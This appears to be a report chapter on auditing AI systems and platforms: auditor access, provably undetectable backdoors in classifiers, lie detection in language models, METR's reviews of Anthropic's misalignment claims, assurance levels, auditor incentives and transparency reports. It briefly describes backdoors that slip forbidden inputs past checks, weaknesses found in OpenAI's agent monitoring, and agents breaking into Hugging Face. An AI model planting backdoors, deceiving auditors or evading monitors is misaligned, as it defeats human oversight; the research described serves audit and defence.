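The right kind of access depends on the claim. Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits in which they separately varied access to internals, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's detection model:

- To estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, auditors gained more from extra queries than from internals. The answer was already in the outputs, and they mostly needed more of them.
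- To detect an operator who secretly returned the model's answer to a different input, auditors needed internals. With only the final yes-or-no answers they did no better than chance, however many queries they made.
- To detect lies by large language models, 100 conversations plus one layer of activations gave an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than 3,000 conversations without activations (0.90). The two together gave 0.98.

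The second simulation is closest to the scope problem because its operator shows the auditor something other than the real system. But its models were tiny classifiers with five input values, so the figures may not carry over to a large language model. The lie detectors mostly learned to detect the kind of lie they were trained on. With full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lies, so an auditor who expects one sort of deception may miss another even when she can inspect the system's internals.

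### Behaviour that no inspection can find

Some limits would remain even with perfect tools. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a trainer who hides a *backdoor* in a classifier. A backdoor lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering its input. In the paper's example, a bank buys its loan classifier from a dishonest supplier, who then sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

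When an auditor can only query a model and see its outputs, a trainer can provably add a backdoor to any model such that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of computer security already does. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so an auditor with unlimited time could still find such an input.

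Even an auditor with white-box access, including every weight and all the training data, cannot always detect a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model that rely on random weights, assuming that certain problems in cryptography and statistics are hard to solve. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, yet no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from a clean one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, a 2026 paper, stresses that the result is narrow, covering only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Later researchers extended it to arbitrary networks and language models, but with a cryptographic technique that remains impractical.

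*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a stronger result for one class of deep networks. The first layer must be fixed and random and must compress *n* numbers into *m*, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The later layers must roughly preserve distances. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power then has an advantage of at most about √(*m*/*n*) in telling a backdoored network from one without a backdoor, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses a million numbers into a hundred, this bound is about 1%. The key holder's power is more limited here. She can make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, so that, for example, a forbidden image passes as a harmless one.

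An attacker who can only poison the training data has no such protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved this for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If a training procedure can teach the model which inputs are triggers, an auditor with as many labelled examples can use the same procedure to learn the triggers too. Those examples are hard to get, since an attacker can make triggers rare. The proof also doesn't cover an operator who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

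These theorems show that inspection alone cannot prove, in general, that a model does nothing beyond its mandate. They matter less for detecting a rule against lodgers, such as the claimant's brother on the sofa, because that rule has to respond to ordinary messages, which an auditor can write herself. An undetectable backdoor responds to inputs that only the key holder can produce. A supplier to the benefits office would more plausibly use one to sell a secret phrase that moves a message to the top of the queue.

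### Operators' objections

Operators' most common objection is that access exposes trade secrets. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, considers the training procedure the most revealing of the kinds of access it compares. Even black-box access carries some risk, because anyone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model, so the paper suggests that a cap on queries may be appropriate. Going by Goyal and colleagues' results, an operator who won't share internals could give a fairness auditor more queries instead, but extra queries can't replace internal access for an auditor who suspects that the answers themselves are fake.

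Security is a more serious worry, since a thief who obtains the weights of a powerful model can run it without any of its safeguards. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can use the weights without taking them away. She can work in a secure room on the operator's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Or she can work remotely, developing her analysis on a mock model and then sending it to the operator's servers, which run it on the real model and return only the results. Some results, such as certain products of weights and activations, may still let her reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which the operator can contest a specific request and somebody else decides.

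Tlaie and Farrell also preferred on-site evaluation, but in March 2025 they thought it wasn't feasible yet. The visit to OpenAI's offices suggests that small on-site investigations are now possible, though OpenAI's conditions made that one much weaker than it could have been. Secure rooms and remote access limit what an auditor can take away, but they don't justify restricting what she may ask. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competing AI companies regularly recruit each other's employees.

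Users' privacy is harder to dismiss, because the people an audit should protect may not want the auditor to read their messages either. But the auditor often doesn't need to read them. To check the promise about fraud investigators, she could run a program that returns only the number of messages that reached them. Tlaie and Farrell also suggest *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can infer much about any one person. This works better for measuring patterns than for proving that something never happened, because noise that hides one person's message also hides a single breach.

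Operators also fear that people will game a system once they know how it works. If the benefits office published its list of urgent words, some claimants would use them all. This is a good reason not to publish the list, but the office can still show it to an auditor who has a duty of confidentiality.

A compromise is staged disclosure, in which the auditor starts with outputs and receives more when the first results justify it. Cen and Alur offer a way to decide when they do, by treating an audit as a statistical test with a starting presumption, like the presumption of innocence in court. The presumption matters a great deal for scope claims. If the auditor presumes that the office keeps its promise, an audit with little access will nearly always clear it, because she is very unlikely to see a breach. If the office must show that it keeps its promise, the same lack of evidence counts against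 it, which gives it a reason to open its records.

### Who has a legal right to look

The most developed right of access is in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it now includes search functions and the Act has no category for very large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

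Article 40 creates three levels of access:

- Regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance, and can require an operator to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them.
- Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can request non-public data.
- Other researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, can get data that is already publicly visible on the platform if they meet conditions such as independence from commercial interests.

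The rules for vetted researchers come from a *delegated act*, a more detailed regulation that took effect in October 2025. An applicant must belong to a research organisation, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data secure. Her research must also concern "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or fundamental rights, so a researcher who wants to check whether a company keeps a promise has to connect that promise to such a risk. The regulator then sends the platform a formal request. The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide suitable data.

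It is not yet clear how much researchers have gained. Bruns reports that in a September 2026 keynote, Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS described Article 40 as helpful but imperfect. One problem is that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) found that platforms interpret the word narrowly, as predefined sets of aggregated and anonymised figures. Such figures may be enough to study how a feed treats political content, but they are nearly useless for finding a rare breach because aggregation removes the individual cases a verifier would need.

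The Commission has enforced the right to public data against one company so far. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act, partly because X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for example with automated tools. The other violations concerned X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. The decision didn't test the right to non-public data.

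Where the DSA doesn't apply, researchers mostly depend on the access companies choose to offer. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how X ended its free research API in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024. Article 40 of the DSA also doesn't apply to a benefits office, an employer or a bank, however many people their systems affect.

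Article 40 gives affected people no access to data, even data about how a platform treated them. They can read the yearly risk assessments and outside audits that large platforms must publish, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Scott and Jahangir built an AI search tool to help readers with them.

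The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to a copy of their data and some protection against decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a feed's choice of content might sometimes count as such a decision. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an automated credit check that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure the company actually applied. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

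This right would probably not help the claimant. A case manager reads every message and decides what to do, so the office can argue that no computer made a decision alone. Even if the claimant could get an explanation, it would cover how the office handled her claim, but a copy of her message in a fraud investigator's inbox may not have led to any decision yet.

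## Independent evaluators and whether they can be relied on

The claimant can't inspect the benefits office's system herself, so she depends on somebody the office allows to inspect it. *Third-party evaluation* is the examination of a system or its operator by a body that belongs to neither the operator nor its customers. The best-documented examples come from the companies that build the most capable AI models, because some of their evaluators publish the terms they worked under as well as their findings.

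### One evaluation from commission to publication

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic has been improving its models. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Anyone who audited the benefits office would have to settle the same terms as METR did, even though the pace of Anthropic's research has little to do with benefit claimants.

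In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading AI companies to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and named METR as an example. Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team now had such access. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

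Donors paid for METR's work. METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept many free *tokens*, the units in which companies measure and sell use of their models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's access to Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on this. An operator can therefore narrow an evaluation after it has started, and readers know about this case only because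 METR disclosed it.

According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic could not veto publication but could redact any non-public information. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used this power and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of what it saw but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

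Many people will have learned of METR's result from the news. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The number in the assessment itself is much less certain. The main estimate is that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

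### What METR concluded about Anthropic's own claims

METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's account of the dangers its models pose. In the section on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, Anthropic breaks its argument into eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows in every situation but has gone unnoticed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" to "low".

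Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do the review before the new terms, so Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

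The evaluators' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

Given that last admission, the reassuring verdict is weak evidence, as it would be from any audit that may miss what it looks for. The criticisms are stronger evidence because they rest on what the reviewers read. For instance, the internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made Jurkovic and colleagues think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

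The public and private versions also differed in the section on automated research. The public version, from August, described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

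The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

An earlier review, from May, followed the same pattern. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. Other evidence, including METR's own tests,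 persuaded it to accept the conclusion. In all three reviews, METR accepted the rating but rejected much of the argument for it, so reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would omit its criticism, which is more useful.

METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

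### Four levels of assurance

These reviews differ a lot in depth, and a reader can't tell from the word "independent" alone how deep a review went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of leading developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, now works at AVERI, an institute that develops methods for auditing AI.

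| Level | What the auditors do | What the result supports | Feasible now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | Conclusions about those systems, provided the company's information is right | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and also assess risks across the company | Conclusions about the company's practices, with less taken on trust | A near-term goal |
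| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted, across all relevant systems and processes | Higher confidence, though still without ruling out serious deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Make the checks robust against a company that is trying to deceive them | The company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier developers. It matches the most rigorous work evaluators do today. Most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products, so AAL-1 would be a big step up for many companies.

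"Frontier AI Auditing" calls for the most advanced developers to reach AI Assurance Level 2 (AAL-2) soon, because testing one model leaves out much of the danger. Harm can come from weak security, poor decision-making, or a model the company uses internally and never releases. The paper doesn't recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 yet, since nobody has the technology or the organisation to carry them out, but it proposes research and pilot projects to change that.

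METR's October review is at the lower end of this scale, since the reviewers read one document that the company had written about itself. The November assessment is closer to AAL-2, but only on the speed of research, the single question it covered. METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data, but Anthropic withdrew one part of the plan.

The level of audit the claimant needs depends on what she is worried about. An AAL-1 audit might find that the benefits office's model has learned something odd. But if she worries that the office is lying about the fraud team, she needs AAL-4, the only level meant to rule out deception by the organisation being audited. A small public office is easier to examine than an AI company, so an auditor might get close to that level without new technology. The auditor would still have to search the office's records directly instead of accepting an account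 of them.

One reason for caution about the proposal is that its contributors include people from AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, who would benefit if companies had to buy or host more evaluations. Another is that its four categories of risk (misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction) don't obviously cover an operator that uses people's data in ways it said it wouldn't, so an auditor could carry out a good frontier audit without checking such a promise.

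A company that sees an evaluator's test questions can prepare for them, but if it hands over its model instead, somebody may steal it. AVERI has tried a way to avoid both problems. In a pilot described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, without seeing the model's weights. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. It then gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so Gemini's users learned nothing from the pilot about whether Gemini is safe. The pilot is decent evidence that such a test can be run, although parts of it still depended on trusting Google.

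### Conflicts of interest

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. METR refuses cash but accepts tokens worth a lot of money. Some of its funding came through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, whose own funder gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

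The objection about funding is weaker than the one about tokens. The funding trail is long, and Gyges concedes there's no proof that anyone meant the money to reach METR. METR has also raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so no single donor should be able to dictate its findings. The tokens are a more direct link, since losing them would make METR's research harder.

A company's power to end an evaluator's access looks like the most serious problem. According to Bot Mutiny, METR itself noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an honest evaluator in this position could go easy on a company by repeatedly choosing the milder of two defensible wordings.

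However, METR has published findings unwelcome to Anthropic, including its view that the models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold and its disclosure about the redactions. METR also disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. This record is good evidence that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic, but neither it nor Gyges's suspicion can show which criticisms, if any, METR softened or left out.

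There is experimental evidence on how far an auditor's incentives can distort results, though it comes from factories. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, certain polluting plants must have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator. It involved 473 plants, about half of which kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

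- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems simultaneously and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference can't be due only to more honest auditors taking part. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

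Whoever picks and pays auditors can greatly change the result, even when what they measure is simple. That lesson applies well to AI evaluation, though the effect probably won't be the same size. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so nobody knows what random assignment or central payment would do alone. METR doesn't take fees, so one of the two main pressures on Gujarat's auditors is much weaker in its case, although the company still chooses its evaluator.

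A bigger difference between auditing chimney emissions and evaluating AI is how well each can be measured. A second engineer can check an emissions reading by putting the same instrument into the same chimney. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) stresses that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Without a reliable second measurement, nobody can reward an evaluator for accuracy. Randomly assigning evaluators to companies would also help less if the few qualified evaluators all know people at the few companies.

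The fall in pollution is the least transferable result, because the plants faced a regulator that could punish them. METR can only publish.

Auditing a benefits office may be more like auditing a Gujarati factory than auditing Anthropic is, because whether a message reached the fraud team is a factual question. A second auditor could trace the same messages and compare answers. A city could have its own audit office choose an auditor at random and pay the auditor from a central budget. This reform seems inexpensive and wouldn't require progress in AI research. Brundage and colleagues recommend related safeguards for frontier AI audits, including disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and companies, and a body that audits the auditors. They also call for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies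 they audit.

### Audits that the law requires

An operator can't simply decline an audit that the law demands. It may still have a lot of influence over who does it.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. To limit conflicts of interest, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row and may not take a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

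The first audit reports came out in late 2024, mostly from the big accounting firms. Auditors rate compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". They generally found that platforms met most of their obligations, often with comments, but gave negative conclusions on some. Some auditors gave no conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, though worried users would probably check those first.

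Before the Act was final, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) warned in *Taming the Few* that auditors who depend on a few very large clients could be captured by them. Keller (2024), in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, argues that Article 37 audits push platforms to reduce decisions about speech to what is easy to count and document. The Act also leaves many terms vague, and auditors have often tested a platform against its own definitions of them. If the benefits office could define "influence", an auditor might truthfully confirm that, by the office's definition, the system doesn't influence decisions.

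The audits also did not prompt the Commission's best-known case. In December 2023, about a year before the first audit reports appeared, the Commission opened the investigation that led to X's fine. Still, the reports record the conclusion a professional firm was prepared to sign on each obligation, so regulators and researchers have specific claims to contradict.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have had an independent bias audit within the past year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The audit's central figure is the *impact ratio*, the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Employers must publish this number, but the law sets no minimum, so an audit can meet the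 legal requirement however low the ratio is.

Very few employers seem to publish anything under New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (under 5%) and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law, doesn't use such a tool, or interpreted the definition in its own favour.

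Enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Like the repeated measurements in Gujarat, the second review provided evidence about the first inspectors as well as the companies.

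Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. The evidence from Gujarat and New York suggests that their value will depend mostly on who selects the auditors and whether anybody checks the auditors' work. Even good audits would cover the company that builds a model, not what a benefits office does with the model's output.

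### Whether audits lend credibility they haven't earned

Some critics think bad audits are worse than none, because an operator can use them to reassure people who should still be worried. This is sometimes called *audit-washing*. METR faced a version of this problem when people started to assume it had conducted audits or provided meaningful oversight. It clarified that it had never meant to claim either.

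The Gujarat figures show how little a clean report can tell a reader. Of every 100 plants under the old system, 59 exceeded the limit, but auditors reported only 7 as over it and cleared the other 93. Even if all 7 were over, the other 52 plants over the limit received clean reports, so 52 of the 93 clean reports (56%) were false. Someone who ignored the audits and assumed that each plant had a 59% chance of being over the limit would have been almost as well informed as someone who read them. Anyone who took the clean reports at face value would have been much worse off than if there had been no audits.

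If the reform cut those 52 false reports by 80%, to about 10, and the plants polluted as before, there would be 51 clean reports, about a fifth of them false. That is still a lot, but a clean report would be well worth reading. The charge therefore holds for audits that almost never find anything, but not for auditing in general.

METR's reviews of Anthropic are an intermediate case. Nobody knows how often METR would miss a serious problem, so its agreement with Anthropic's ratings should reassure people only slightly. The reviews were still useful, because without them the public wouldn't have learned that Anthropic's private estimate was closer to 2 than its public wording suggested.

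Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders have to trust only that they aren't lying, not that they got every difficult judgement right. Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She thinks METR came fairly close to this standard in its investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's assessment of Anthropic, six weeks after she published her essay, fell well short of it because of the redactions.

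A reader of an audit statement can check several things without technical knowledge:

- Which claim did the auditors examine, in which version of the system and on which dates? Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, because a system can change within days.
- Who chose the auditors, who paid them and who could have sent them home? Free services and job offers count too.
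- What did the auditors inspect themselves, and what did the operator tell them?
- Could the operator veto or redact the report, and do the conclusions depend on anything it removed? In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI companies, the evaluators could write that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no further redacted information was important to their conclusions. In November they had to write nearly the opposite about Anthropic.
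- Whose definitions did the auditors use?
- If there had been a breach, how likely were they to find it? A statement that doesn't address this may be describing an audit that could hardly have failed.

Suppose the benefits office announces that "an independent auditor has confirmed that our system operates as intended". This tells the claimant almost nothing, since she doesn't know what the office intends. A more useful statement would explain that the city's audit office appointed and paid the auditor, who in March drew 3,000 messages at random from the live system, traced every copy through the benefits office's records and found none with the fraud team. It would also disclose that the auditor could not examine the backup archive and that the benefits office had no right to change her report. By the rule of three, up to about 100 messages a month could still be forwarded to the fraud team,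 and the archive would remain unchecked. But the claimant would know what the auditor had checked and what she herself still had to take on trust.

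## Transparency reports and public registers

Operators also publish their own accounts of what their systems do, which anyone can read. In a *transparency report*, usually issued periodically, an operator states what its system did or what demands it has received from others. Other documents describe how a system works or list the systems a government uses. Readers can check different things with each kind of document.

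| Document | What a reader can check | What she still has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report of government demands | How the number of demands changes, and how often the operator complied by its own count | That the operator counted every demand, and that data doesn't leave by another route |
| Report of what a system did | Whether the figures agree with each other, with other records and with what users received | That no action is missing from all the records |
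| Description of a system (system card, published prompt or behaviour specification) | Whether the system's answers fit the description | That the description belongs to the system now running |
| Public register of government algorithms | Whether a system she already knows about has an entry | That systems she has never heard of have entries too |

### Government demands for chat records

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments sent the company 146 requests for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026, 620 requests for other data, such as names and payment details, and 28 emergency requests. In the second half of 2024, the figures were 13, 57 and 1 respectively.

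OpenAI's report on the second half of 2025 shows how often the company disclosed user data, which its less detailed 2026 figures do not. In that period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, 146 of 224 non-content requests and 1 of 10 emergency requests. The content came from 84 accounts, or roughly one user in 10 million, given that more than a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT every week.

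Anthropic's numbers are much smaller. It reported no requests for the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported 2 requests for content and 20 for other data, and it provided data in response to both content requests and 7 of the others. It also received 7 requests to preserve data while an agency sought legal authority to see it. In July 2026, Anthropic updated its transparency hub with figures for the first half of the year, including 11.4 million banned accounts, but the newest report on government demands listed there still covered 2025.

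In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets the rules for police access to stored messages. Broadly, the police need a search warrant from a judge to get the contents, but only a subpoena to get basic account details. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act protects both a user's prompts and the model's answers. Courts have long treated a visit to a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end, and they have counted search queries as contents.

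Federal investigators seem to agree. A Homeland Security agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pfefferkorn's argument is persuasive but isn't a court ruling, so company policy still matters. OpenAI requires "a valid warrant or equivalent" before it discloses content. xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves unclear what it would accept for a user's prompts.

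The number of requests can also understate how many people are affected. Pfefferkorn warns that if OpenAI can identify one account from a prompt that account sent, it can probably list every account that sent a particular prompt. A warrant for such a list would count as only one request. The number of accounts is therefore more useful, but OpenAI's headline figures for 2026 don't include it.

### Testing a platform's record of its own actions

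The EU's Digital Services Act has created an unusually detailed public record of how platforms restrict their users. When a platform removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account, it must send the user a *statement of reasons* and submit a version to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry gives the type of restriction, the grounds for it and whether software was involved. Platforms also publish totals in transparency reports, which readers can compare with the database.

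In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) made this comparison for eight platforms in the second half of 2025, the first period under the Commission's standard templates. They collected all 630 million statements that the platforms submitted. The table shows restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. In principle, the two columns should match.

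| Platform | Entries in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's own report (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions as it had entered in the database. X's column is empty because the company submits statements only about illegal content. For actions that followed a notice of illegal content, Snapchat had far more entries in the database (1,755,538) than actions in its report (2,961).

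These gaps show that the records disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Trujillo and colleagues point out that platforms may count the same actions differently, and that the comparison can't reveal an action missing from both records. An operator could therefore hide an action by omitting it from both.

Facts from outside the platform can expose other errors. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even if every Dutch business and tourist counted as a user, the total would be under 30 million. X declared that almost none of its moderation decisions in the DSA Transparency Database involved automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because X made practically all of those decisions on the day the content appeared. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of the database's first 100 days, also found that X was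 the most inconsistent platform.

A reader can also check a report's categories against its total. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, added up the categories in Instagram's first transparency report under the Act. The report gave a total of 76.3 million removals, but the named categories accounted for only 4.9 million. The other 71.4 million, or 94%, were included in the total as "other violations" but had no line of their own. Many may have been spam, because the next report listed spam separately, with 29.6 million removals, and the unexplained remainder fell to 1.4 million. The first report's total may have been correct, but its readers couldn't tell what most of the removals were for.

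Sekwenz and colleagues also compared account terminations with the database. Instagram's third report listed 5.4 million more terminations than the database, and its fourth listed 5.3 million fewer. Because the gap changed direction, nobody can correct the figures by assuming one source always undercounts.

For an affected person, the most important comparison is between the official record and what happened to her, but the database can't help her much with it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, platforms must remove personal data from the entries, so she can't look up her own case. She can still notice if she never received a statement.

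*The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes how Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, proved that X had restricted his account without telling him. In autumn 2023 Mekić posted a criticism of a proposed EU law against child abuse material, and other users then told him they were having trouble finding his account. When he asked X about it, the company took a month to reply with a general description of its policy. In January 2024 X's lawyers confirmed that his posts had triggered a restriction, which X had since reversed. In July an Amsterdam court ruled that X had breached its duty to inform him.

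Anyone could search for Mekić's account, so he could show that X had hidden it. Leerssen notes that users would find it much harder to prove that a platform had shown their posts to fewer people. Getting the underlying data is also slow. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that X had given the user only about 10% of the data it held on him, citing company secrets, before an appeal court ordered full access in April 2026.

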